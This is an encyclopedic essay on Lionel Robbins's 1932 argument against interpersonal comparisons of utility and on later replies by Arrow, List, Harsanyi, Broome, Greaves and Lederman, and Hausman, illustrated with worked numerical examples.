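# Lionel Robbins's objection to interpersonal utility comparisons and the replies to it

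## Robbins's argument that different people's satisfactions cannot be compared, 1932–1951

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or would gain more than another from a change. People make such judgements all the time. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. They agree to have the chowder because he minds more than she does. Governments also make such comparisons when they tax some citizens to benefit others. Utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should bring about the greatest total welfare, depends on them entirely, because nobody can add up different people's welfare without a common unit.

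In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that claims about total utility are therefore not scientific findings. Over the next two decades many economists tried to rebuild the theory of welfare without such comparisons. Others, notably John Harsanyi, tried to restore them. The problem has since recurred in AI, where one system may have to act on the preferences of many people.

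### Ordinal and cardinal utility

In modern usage, a utility is a number that represents how high an option stands in one person's preferences. Older writers often used the word to mean felt satisfaction. Arthur Cecil Pigou, the Cambridge economist whose work founded welfare economics as a separate field, still did so in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Pigou, 1951), where he warned that the satisfaction a thing yields is not always proportional to the strength of the desire for it. Robbins wrote mostly about satisfaction, but his argument applies to both senses.

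With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters. If Ann prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 represent her preferences, and 100, 3 and 2 do so equally well. With cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the differences matter too, so the first set of numbers implies that moving from Z to Y gives Ann six tenths of the gain from moving from Z to X. Economists usually derive cardinal utilities from a person's preferences between gambles and call the result von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so replacing a cardinal utility *u* with *a* + *bu*, for any positive *b*, loses no information.

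A comparison between people can concern levels or gains. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, writes a comparison of levels as *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ⱼ(*y*), meaning that person *i* in situation *x* is at least as well off as person *j* in situation *y*. A comparison of gains gives the ratio between what *i* gains from one change and what *j* gains from another. Helping whoever is worst off requires comparing levels, while maximizing total utility requires comparing gains.

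### The argument of the *Essay*

Robbins made his case in the second section of the sixth chapter of *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). The quotations below are from the revised second edition (1935) except where the first edition is named.

According to Robbins, most English economists accepted as axiomatic an argument for redistribution based on the law of diminishing marginal utility. Under this law, the more a person has of anything, the less that person values one more unit of it. Applied to income, this means that the more income people have, the less they value an extra pound, from which it was inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man. On this reasoning, a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility and is "economically justified", provided it does not appreciably reduce production.

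Robbins accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility but rejected its use to compare a rich man's satisfaction with a poor man's. The law describes how a single person ranks the uses of scarce goods. It implies that a man with £2,000 values his next pound less than he would if he had £1,000, but it implies nothing about how much someone else with £1,000 values his. Suppose the poor man's utility is the logarithm of his income and the rich man's is three times the logarithm of his. Both men obey the law. At incomes of £1,000 and £2,000, however, an extra pound adds about 1/1,000 to the poor man's utility and 3/2,000 to the rich man's, so a transfer from rich to poor lowers the total. A defender of redistribution must assume that the two men have the same capacity for satisfaction to exclude this case.

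Robbins pointed out that economists can explain markets without that assumption. When he buys bread at sixpence a loaf, he weighs the bread against the other things sixpence would buy, and the baker has an order of preferences too. The theory of exchange involves comparing the two orders, but it never requires comparing the satisfaction Robbins gets from the loaf with the satisfaction the baker gets from the sixpence.

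Robbins then offered a test that he thought decisive. If two observers disagree about whether A, at certain prices, prefers *n* to *m*, they can ask him or, if they distrust introspection, offer him the choice and watch what he does. If they disagree about whether A, on £1,000 a year, gets more satisfaction than B, on £2,000, they can ask both men. But A may say that he gets more at the margin and B may say the opposite, and the observers have no way to tell who is right. Robbins argued that a blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and that people can introspect only on their own minds. He concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

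In this passage, Robbins wrote in 1932 that introspection does not allow A to "discover" what is going on in B's mind. In the 1935 edition he changed "discover" to "measure". The later claim is weaker and easier to defend, since A may know a good deal about B's mind without being able to measure it.

Robbins knew that people compare satisfactions every day, but he replied that their assumptions differ between times and places, which he took as evidence that the assumptions are conventional. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as their courts assume equal responsibility. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste (the second edition adds "or his race") get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins argued that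 we might call this view hateful and say that it leads to civil strife, but we could not show that the visitor was wrong, "any more than we could show that we were right".

The appeal to diversity is the weakest part of the section. Disagreement between ages does not show that something is a convention, since people in different ages have also disagreed about the size of the earth. The caste example is forceful because of the earlier point about tests and because the visitor claims that his caste feels *everything* ten times as strongly. A uniform difference of that sort would not show in anybody's choices. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point in 1871, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) reprint in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that if the ratio were the same in all directions we would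 never find out.

If Ann's utilities for options X, Y and Z are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.5 and 1, the totals are 1, 1.1 and 1.

| | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Y |
| Sum with Ben's numbers multiplied by ten | 1 | 5.6 | 10 | Z |
| Sum with Ann's numbers multiplied by ten | 10 | 6.5 | 1 | X |

Both people's preferences stay the same from one row of sums to the next. Ann still ranks X first, and she would still accept and refuse exactly the same gambles. The winner changes only because the unit does. A factor smaller than ten can also change the winner. If we leave Ann's numbers alone and multiply Ben's by *k*, the sums are 1, 0.6 + 0.5*k* and *k*, so Y wins only while *k* lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

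Comparing levels of utility raises a separate problem. Adding 2 to each of Ben's numbers leaves Y with the highest sum, since every option gains the same amount. But it changes the result under a rule that picks the option whose worse-off person has the highest utility. On the original numbers, this rule picks Y, where the lower of the two utilities is 0.5 rather than 0. After the addition, it picks X, where Ann now has the lower utility, at 1.

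### Evidence, value and obligation

Robbins made three claims, and some could be true even if others are false. The first is that no evidence can settle a comparison between two people's satisfactions. The second is that such a comparison is "essentially normative", because it contains "an element of conventional valuation". The third is that even a proven increase in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about.

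The claim about evidence does not by itself show that comparisons are normative. Nobody can now find out how many fish were in a given lake ten thousand years ago, but a guess at the number is still a guess about a fact. Conventions need not be value judgements either. Geographers measure longitude from Greenwich by convention, without taking a moral view. Robbins's own example better supports his position, because a legislature that treats people as having equal capacities for satisfaction is deciding how much each person's interests will count.

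Robbins's revisions suggest that he felt the difficulty. In the first edition he wrote that "in our hearts we do not believe that men are equally capable of satisfaction", which is a belief about the magnitudes he had just declared untestable. In 1935 he wrote instead that we do not regard different men's satisfactions from similar means as "equally valuable". The new sentence fits the claim that comparisons are normative, but it changes the subject from how great a satisfaction is to how much it matters.

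The claim about obligation does not depend on the others. Even if a meter could measure everyone's satisfaction, it would not follow from the readings that a government ought to maximise the total. That conclusion needs a further premise, which a utilitarian can supply while agreeing with Robbins on this point. Scarantino separates the two issues in the same way in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*. An economist compares satisfactions when calculating the total utility a policy produces, and makes a value judgement when saying that the policy ought to be adopted.

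### Equal capacity as a working assumption

In the preface to the second edition, Robbins denied what many readers had thought, that he was telling economists to stay out of politics. The *Essay* supports his denial. In a footnote he wrote that he was perfectly willing to accept equal capacity for satisfaction as a convenient assumption, and he believed "very firmly" that in modern conditions a society run on any other assumption is unstable. But hearing the assumption presented as a fact filled him with indignation, which in the first edition (1932) was "unutterable fury". He also softened his verdict on public finance between the two editions. In the first he wrote that the whole part of the theory dealing with "social utility" "goes by the board", and in the second that it "must assume a different significance".

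He was more explicit in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1938), a short comment on a paper by the Oxford economist Roy Harrod. In the opening paragraph he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, published by Mises Wire, quotes the comment at greater length. In the comment, Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations which do not treat people as if they were equal are in most cases "morally revolting". He asked only that economists make their conclusion conditional, saying that the transfer increases social welfare *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction. He said this assumption comes from outside economics and its justification is "more ethical than scientific", but he agreed with Harrod that economists should make it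 and work out what follows.

Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, identifies a group of economists who considered comparisons normative but still accepted them as a basis for policy. Judging by the "Comment", Robbins belongs in that group.

Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, thought Robbins could not consistently accept equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical assumption. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argued that even an ethical assumption must mean something, and that "equal capacity for satisfaction" means nothing if satisfaction has no unit. The objection would succeed if Robbins had held that comparisons are meaningless, but he held that nobody can verify them, and an unverifiable statement can still serve as an assumption. An assumption can also supply the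 missing unit. For example, a legislature could decide to count the step from destitution to comfort as the same gain for every citizen, which would define "equal".

The "Comment" also counts against the usual story about the *Essay*, in which Pigou defended progressive taxation by appeal to diminishing marginal utility and Robbins refuted him by banning comparisons from economics. The historian of economics Roger Backhouse has doubted that Pigou was the target at all. The text gives this doubt some support, since Robbins names Francis Edgeworth and Edwin Cannan as authorities for the redistribution argument and does not mention Pigou in that section. Pigou's theory was still vulnerable because, as Scarantino points out, nobody can calculate a community's economic welfare without comparing its members.

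### The Pareto criterion and Arrow's theorem

Scarantino found that reviewers in the 1930s were mostly hostile to the *Essay*. But economic theory was already moving in its direction. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen credited the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with showing that observable conduct reveals a scale of preferences but not any particular utility function behind it. Economists who accepted this were left with only ordinal utilities, which cannot be added even for one person.

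They turned to the Pareto criterion, by which one situation is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The criterion doesn't require adding or comparing different people's satisfactions, so it often gives no answer. Ann and Ben rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so it cannot rank any two of them. It also gives no answer about any tax that the taxpayer would rather not pay. In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, both of whom had belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, tried to extend the criterion by asking whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Scarantino dates the "New Welfare Economics" from their papers and counts the elimination of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations.

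Kenneth Arrow went furthest in excluding interpersonal comparisons. His *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) rests on the view, which List quotes, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a stronger claim than Robbins had made. Arrow asked what rule could turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking. He required that the rule follow unanimous preferences, that it rank each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and that no one person's preferences always prevail. He proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

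List's survey of later results shows how much of this depends on excluding interpersonal comparisons. Even with cardinal utilities in place of ordinal ones, no rule satisfies the conditions if utilities cannot be compared across people. Once either levels or gains can be compared, some rules do, including choosing the option with the largest total utility. Whether social choice therefore needs such comparisons is still disputed. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice theorists have refuted a narrow version of the claim that it does, but argues that a broader version survives.

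### List's reply

After Arrow, the orthodox position in economics was that interpersonal comparisons of utility are impossible because evidence cannot settle them. List agrees that evidence cannot settle them but denies that this makes them impossible. According to List, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that such comparisons are impossible unless utility is understood as the satisfaction of preferences.

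He calls a statement *underdetermined* when the evidence is consistent with it but does not imply it, and *indeterminate* when, in addition, no independent fact would make it true or false. People can still have good grounds for adopting a statement of either kind. He bases this on the philosopher W. V. Quine's account of translation. A foreign speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. Everything the speaker does fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations. People still translate, because they use conventions and simplicity to choose one scheme from the many that fit.

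List supposes that the sceptic has far more evidence than anyone will ever collect. As the example above showed, complete knowledge of how Ann and Ben rank options and gambles does not fix the units of their utilities, so List adds observable signs of utility, such as facial expressions, heartbeat or neural activity. These do not fix the units either. Someone can multiply Ann's utilities by ten and still fit the observations by supposing that each unit of her utility produces a tenth as much smiling. Ruling this out requires assuming that everybody converts utility into the observable sign in the same way, and no observation establishes that.

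List sees two ways of breaking the tie. One is to stipulate that two conditions, such as deprivation and having all one wants, each have the same utility for everyone. Together with cardinal utilities, this makes both levels and gains comparable. The other is to assume equal conversion as a principle of parsimony, supposing no hidden differences between people without observable evidence for them. *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (2015), whose subtitle calls the problem "epistemic not impossible", argues more confidently that there are facts about how people's welfare compares and that we merely know them imperfectly.

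List's reply counts more against the economists who concluded that comparisons are impossible than against Robbins. Robbins did write that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", which List's conclusion appears to contradict. But in the next paragraph Robbins describes people comparing satisfactions by convention, and says that a social scheme built on such conventions can be justified by general convenience or by "ultimate standards of obligation". His remark about blood tests also anticipates List's point about observable signs.

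Robbins and List still disagree about how arbitrary the tie-breaker is. In the "Comment" Robbins called the assumption of equal capacity "an arbitrary element", whereas List thinks the tie can be broken non-arbitrarily. They hardly differ over List's stipulation about deprivation, because List himself describes it as normative. They differ more over parsimony, because if it is a rule of good scientific method, the visitor's claim that his caste has a tenfold capacity is badly reasoned as well as offensive, and comparisons regain some of the scientific standing that Robbins denied them.

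Rossi doubts that parsimony can justify such comparisons. A theory on which the strengths of Ann's and Ben's preferences are comparable predicts and explains the same behaviour as a theory on which they are not, because comparability plays no part in causing what either of them does. He adds that simplicity may be a reason to use a theory without being a reason to believe it. If he is right, those who reject the visitor's claim are still deciding how to treat people, as Robbins said.

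## Harsanyi's reply from preferences between lives, 1953 onwards

The economist John Harsanyi thought that preferences could supply the common unit Robbins had found missing. People have preferences about what happens to them, but they can also prefer being one person in one situation to being another person in another. Anyone who can rank being Ann with one option against being Ben with a different one has put Ann and Ben on a single scale. Harsanyi published this idea in 1953, and in 1955 he added a theorem that gives a different argument for adding up utilities. Both arguments start from utilities derived from people's preferences between gambles.

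### How gambles yield utilities

Ann ranks X above Y and Y above Z. We can find out how far above by offering her a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that gives her X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. She takes the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and refuses it if *p* is close to 0. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, and we give X the value 1 and Z the value 0, her utility for Y is 0.6. Ben, whose favourite is Z, is indifferent between Y and an even chance of Z or X, so his utility for Y is 0.5.

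The method works if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can rank any two prospects, and the rankings are transitive. If one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we mix each with the same chance of a third. And no prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show that the rest follows by substitution. Take an even chance of X or Y for Ann. Y is worth the same to her as a 0.6 chance of X, so the gamble is worth the same as a 0.8 chance of X. This 0.8 is the average of her utilities for X and Y. The value of any gamble is likewise the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

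Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that differences in utility therefore correspond to choices. If Ann gains more in moving from Z to Y than from Y to X, she would take Y for certain over an even chance of X or Z. But these choices all concern Ann's own prospects, so they don't connect her unit of utility with Ben's.

### The aggregation theorem

The theorem of 1955, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

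1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. The moral ranking of prospects, from better to worse overall, satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the two are equally good.

It follows that the moral value of any outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Write (*a*, *b*) for an outcome in which Ann's utility is *a* and Ben's is *b*, each on a scale from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and write *W* for moral value. Compare two gambles. One is an even chance of (*a*, *b*) or (0, 0), so that Ann and Ben do well or badly together. The other is an even chance of (*a*, 0) or (0, *b*), so that exactly one of them does well. Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both gambles, and Ben has an even chance of *b* or 0, so neither of them minds which they face. By the third premise the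 gambles are equally good, and by the second their values are averages. With *W*(0, 0) set at zero, this gives

*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).

Now hold Ben at his worst. Ann is indifferent between *a* for certain and a chance *a* of her best outcome, and Ben is unaffected, so *W*(*a*, 0) is *a* times *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben. Calling the two constants *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ, we get

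*W*(*a*, *b*) = *w*ₐ*a* + *w*ᵦ*b*.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi did not state this assumption explicitly until 1992. Other proofs do not need it.

The weight *w*ₐ is the moral value of giving Ann her best outcome and Ben his worst, and the premises do not fix it. If we add that an outcome is better whenever someone gains and nobody loses, both weights must be positive, but any positive weights satisfy the premises. Equal weights select Y, as before, but doubling Ben's weight selects Z. Because each person's unit is arbitrary, we can always choose units in which both weights equal 1, but the choice of units then determines how much each person's utility counts, as the weights did.

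A moral ranking of this kind must settle whether it is better to give Ann her best outcome or Ben his. The philosopher John Broome concluded in 1987 that the theorem assumes that comparisons are possible. On this reading, we make the comparison when we judge whose benefit counts for more, and the weights reflect that judgement. Richard Jeffrey had put the point more constructively in 1971, claiming that we can derive a complete set of comparisons from the individual rankings and a social ranking we judge to be fair.

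A large weight can express two different judgements. Someone may double Ben's weight because Ben stands to gain twice as much, or because Ben matters twice as much. Robbins's visitor, who ranked his own caste above another, could have given either reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore hold, as Harsanyi did, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons of welfare. In 1955 Harsanyi claimed that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* he made such comparisons, even when he lacks the facts to make them objectively. Robbins could have accepted this, since he too thought that people must adopt some assumption about comparisons before they can judge policies.

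Requiring impartiality does not remove the difficulty. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights are equal, on a common scale, if swapping two people's levels of welfare never makes an outcome better or worse. But to apply that rule, we must already know when Ann and Ben are at the same level.

### Extended preferences and conversion ratios

Harsanyi's other argument gives a way to find the weights. An observer imagines being Ann, with her tastes and upbringing as well as her circumstances, and does the same for Ben. The observer forms *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. To judge a policy morally, the observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person it affects.

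Harsanyi required the observer to respect each person's own tastes. When imagining life as Ann, the observer must rank situations, and gambles between them, as Ann ranks them. This requirement is the *principle of acceptance*. It implies that the observer's utility for being Ann in situation *s* has the form

*c*ₐ + *k*ₐ*u*ₐ(*s*),

where *u*ₐ is Ann's own utility. Ben's has the same form with constants *c*ᵦ and *k*ᵦ. The numbers *k*ₐ and *k*ᵦ are conversion ratios, which put everybody's utilities in the observer's unit, much as exchange rates put different currencies into dollars.

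Suppose one observer is indifferent between two gambles. The first is an even chance of being Ann in X or Ben in X. The second is an even chance of being Ann in Z or Ben in Y. The constants *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ cancel, which leaves *k*ₐ × 1 + *k*ᵦ × 0 = *k*ₐ × 0 + *k*ᵦ × 0.5. So *k*ᵦ is twice *k*ₐ, and this observer doubles Ben's numbers before adding them to Ann's. A second observer has different extended preferences and counts the distance between Ann's worst and best options as twice the distance between Ben's.

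| | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer (Ben's numbers doubled) | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | Z |
| Second observer (Ann's numbers doubled) | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | X |

Each observer can compare levels as well. If the first observer is also indifferent between being Ann in Z and being Ben in X, then *c*ₐ equals *c*ᵦ, and Ann at her worst is exactly as well off as Ben at his.

Both observers satisfy the axioms and respect Ann's and Ben's tastes but reach opposite conclusions. Harsanyi therefore needs a reason to think that observers who understood Ann and Ben well enough would agree.

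### The argument that observers would agree

Harsanyi's reason is that differences in taste have causes. In his 2008 account, people's utility functions differ because their psychological characteristics differ, and these come from genes, education and experience. The same laws connect these characteristics with utilities in everybody, so a single function, *V*, gives the utility of any situation to a person of any character. He called the underlying assumption the *similarity postulate*, which holds that people in similar situations will react similarly once we allow for differences in taste and background. It resembles List's principle of parsimony, and it implies that the caste of Robbins's visitor has no hidden extra capacity.

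On this view, comparisons are estimates of *V*. Harsanyi admits that the estimates are often poor, especially across cultures, and that he might never know whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art truly enjoy it or deceive themselves. But a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless, and he thinks economists influenced by logical positivism exaggerated the difficulty of judging ordinary pleasures and misfortunes.

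In a 1977 book, he applied the same reasoning to extended preferences. If two observers disagree about whose life they would rather have, something must have caused the disagreement. If the descriptions of the lives include those causes, the observers will be comparing the same complete objects under the same psychological laws, so they should agree.

The last step fails, as Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows with a simpler case. Suppose that your preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on your age *t*, and that we represent them by

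*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

If you have more comfort than excitement, *U* rises with age, but this does not mean that you like getting older. Dividing *U* by *t*/100 gives log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*. At each age, this represents the same preferences as *U*, but it falls as you get older if *e* is greater than 1. Age determines what you prefer, but neither formula shows whether you prefer being old.

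The causes of extended preferences work in the same way. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's character, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character. He expects an adviser to prefer the reverse. He can include in the description of each life everything that produced that person's tastes, but he still chooses between the lives with the values that his own history gave him. A universal psychological law would predict his disagreement with the adviser, and also the disagreement between the two observers of Ann and Ben.

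Harsanyi's discussion contains a second argument for agreement. If I took on all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of me would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Ann. The same is true for you. If rational and informed people prefer whatever would be better for them, you and I must have the same preference. Broome accepts everything except the assumption about what rational and informed people prefer. He values adding to knowledge and the adviser values an opulent life, and he doubts that either is irrational or misinformed.

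### Whether a preference can make the comparison true

Agreement would not be enough for someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory, the view that a person's welfare consists in the world being as that person prefers. Daniel Hausman explained why in 1995, using two people, Ira and Jill. On this theory, Ira's welfare depends on Ira's preferences and Jill's on Jill's, so a bystander's preference for being Ira rather than Jill cannot make Ira better off than Jill. Broome had made much the same point in 1993.

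Harsanyi could answer that the bystander's preference is evidence of the comparison and does not create it. But the preference must then be evidence of some further fact. If that fact is about felt satisfaction, Robbins's original problem remains, with A and B each insisting that he gets more from his income. If it is about the satisfaction of preferences, the bystander can estimate only Ira's ranking and Jill's ranking, which have no common unit.

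The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed a revision that avoids Hausman's objection. He doubts that Ann can literally prefer being Ben, since she knows that she could not possibly be him. He therefore treats her "extended preference" between two people's lives as a judgement that one of them is better off, and a judgement does not have to make itself true. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that this gives up the original project of basing comparisons on preferences. The preference-satisfaction theorist still has to explain what makes such judgements correct.

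Greaves and Lederman think Adler conceded too much, because extended preferences make sense as they stand. They borrow a case from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket before realising that he was the shopper making the mess. He learned a fact about his own place in the world, not just about the world itself. Philosophers represent such beliefs with pairs of a possible world and a person within it, and preferences can rank the same pairs. Ann can have such preferences without forgetting who she is, because people often prefer things they know to be false, such as being well when they are ill.

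They nevertheless conclude that extended preferences cannot rescue the preference-satisfaction theory. Their argument relies on the principle of acceptance. Suppose that Ann and Ben both prefer situation P to situation Q, but that everybody would rather be Ann in Q than Ben in P, and Ben in Q than Ann in P. If we follow both each person's preferences about their own life and unanimous extended preferences, the resulting ranking is circular. Ann in P is better off than Ann in Q, who is better off than Ben in P, who is better off than Ben in Q, who is better off than Ann in P. The principle of acceptance prevents this, because it forbids Ann to prefer Q when she imagines being Ben.

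But rational people can violate the principle. Olga, an academic, may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather live an academic's life even if she held those values and that life left them unsatisfied. A theorist who allows such preferences loses the connection between welfare and each person's own preferences.

The theorist might instead require that rational, informed people never prefer a worse life. This restores the principle of acceptance, but whenever two such people disagree about two lives, neither life can be better than the other, and almost all lives become incomparable. A stricter requirement, that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, guarantees agreement but makes the explanation circular: one life is better because rational people prefer it, and their preference is rational because the life is better. The last of these three outcomes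 is at least consistent, but it does not help us find out whether Ann's gain exceeds Ben's.

### Combining observers who disagree

If observers differ, perhaps some rule can combine their extended preferences into one ranking of lives. Adler suggested counting one life as at least as good as another only when everybody's extended preferences agree that it is. But in a large country, somebody will disagree about almost every pair. If even one rational person thinks education makes a life worse, we cannot say that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one.

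Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, prove that a large class of rules has this defect. These rules satisfy Arrow's conditions about unanimity and about ranking each pair separately, but their final rankings need not compare every pair of lives. If a rule ranks one life above a second, and the second above a third, it must rank the first above the third. It must also treat people symmetrically, although it may give Ann's preferences a special role in comparing Ann's own possible lives if it does the same for Ben.

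If people's rational preferences can vary widely enough, any such rule gives every person a veto. If Ann strictly prefers one life to another, the rule cannot rank the second above the first, whatever everyone else thinks. Using the observers' utilities instead of their rankings does not remove the veto as long as the rule must still rank each pair separately.

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up that condition, since they know of no good argument for it here. The Borda count does without it, giving each life points according to its place in each observer's ranking. But anyone willing to rely on places in a ranking could apply the same idea directly to Ann's and Ben's ordinary preferences, without using extended ones. Greaves and Lederman find more promise in a rule that selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the observers' rankings, though it would need adapting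 to utilities. The theorem therefore leaves the project open, but Hausman's objection applies to any rule that combines observers' preferences, because if one bystander's preference cannot make Ira better off than Jill, it is hard to see how a million bystanders' preferences could.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether utilities derived from gambles measure welfare, even if everyone agrees on the conversion ratios.

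Ann's utility of 0.6 for Y may mean that Y gives her six tenths of the welfare she could gain. It may also mean that Y gives her less than that, and that she accepts it because she dislikes risk. Suppose that Y gives Ann 0.36 of the possible gain in welfare and Ben 0.25, and that each person's utility is the square root of his or her welfare. Their choices between gambles stay exactly as they were. With equal weights, the three options have these totals:

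| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sum of welfare | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |

Y has the highest total utility and the lowest total welfare. Someone who maximised the sum of utilities here would in effect give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. This view, prioritarianism, is a rival of utilitarianism. To recover utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs a further premise, that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it offers more expected welfare. That premise implies that a guaranteed amount of welfare is no better than an even chance of twice as much or nothing, which many people will reject.

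In 1976 Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which the character who speaks for him says that his numbers for welfare come from introspection. Harsanyi saw no problem with this, and in a 1977 rejoinder he accused Sen of using the utilities to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare. He called this a "camouflage operation".

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no single quantitative meaning that his definition could contradict. She compares it to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, earlier utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for a person without having settled how to measure the difference. Harsanyi used gambles to define that measure,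 and his theorem holds under that definition.

If she is right, whether Y gives Ann 0.6 or 0.36 of her possible gain depends on which measure we choose. Her defence is plausible for comparisons within one life, where we can measure differences in several ways and ordinary language does not clearly favour any of them. But she limits it to those comparisons and accepts that Harsanyi's theorem yields only a weighted sum. We can therefore settle what six tenths of Ann's range means and still not know how much her range counts against Ben's.

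## The zero-one rule and Hausman's argument, 1959–2026

The simplest answer is that Ann's range counts exactly as much as Ben's. The zero-one rule gives each person's best option the value 1 and worst option the value 0, and places everything else in proportion. If *u* is any cardinal utility function that represents a person's preferences, the new value of an option *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*).

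The arbitrary zero and unit cancel out in this fraction, so multiplying Ben's numbers by ten no longer changes the result. Ann's and Ben's utilities for X, Y and Z already run from 0 to 1, so the rule does not change them and Y still has the highest sum. Choosing the option with the highest sum after this rescaling is called *relative utilitarianism*.

### The rule as a fairness device

The mathematician John Isbell proposed the zero-one rule in 1959 as a way of treating people fairly, and most later defenders and critics have discussed it in those terms. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons computer scientists give for rescaling utilities when they design voting and allocation systems. One is that rescaling resembles giving each person one vote. Another is that it blocks a crude kind of cheating. Without rescaling, if a system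 allocates goods to maximise total reported utility, someone who reports enormous numbers for every item will get all of them.

In 1999 the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They replaced his condition about ranking each pair separately with the weaker requirement that redundant options make no difference. An option is redundant if everybody is indifferent between it and some gamble over the other options. Adding a redundant option cannot give anyone a new best or worst, so it doesn't change the zero-one scale. Their other conditions include treating people symmetrically and, when only one person cares, not opposing that person's preference. Together the conditions fix the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

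Robbins could have accepted all this as a decision about how much each person's interests should count.

### Hausman's argument

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argued, on grounds unrelated to fairness, that anyone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare and thinks people's utilities are cardinal and bounded must accept the zero-one rule, because no other comparison is consistent with the theory. Because he thought the rule gives implausible verdicts, he concluded that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. Grilo (2026) published a detailed AI-written summary of the paper under the same title, and Hausman called the summary accurate.

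Hausman begins by taking literally the economists' slogan that utility only represents preference. On this reading, utility is a position in a ranking, not a substance that people have more or less of. Comparing Ira's utility with Jill's means comparing how far the world matches what each of them wants, regardless of how they feel.

Suppose first that we have only ordinal utilities. Then we cannot compare Ira's gain with Jill's, or even two of Ira's own gains. We might still compare levels, saying that Jill is better off if she is higher in her ranking than Ira is in his, and measure height by counting the options above and below each of them. But the count depends on how we divide up the options. If we split "a holiday in France" into a holiday in Paris and a holiday in Nice, we add an option without changing anything Jill cares about. Once we include gambles, there are infinitely many options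 above and below any position except the top and bottom. Even if counting worked, the result would depend on how many possibilities each person had imagined, which seems morally irrelevant.

That leaves at most three places we can compare: the top, the bottom and an undivided middle. Hausman therefore thinks Robbins was right to reject comparisons of ordinal utility but gave the wrong reasons. Even someone who could see into other minds, which Robbins said we cannot do, would find no fact about whether one middle position is higher than another.

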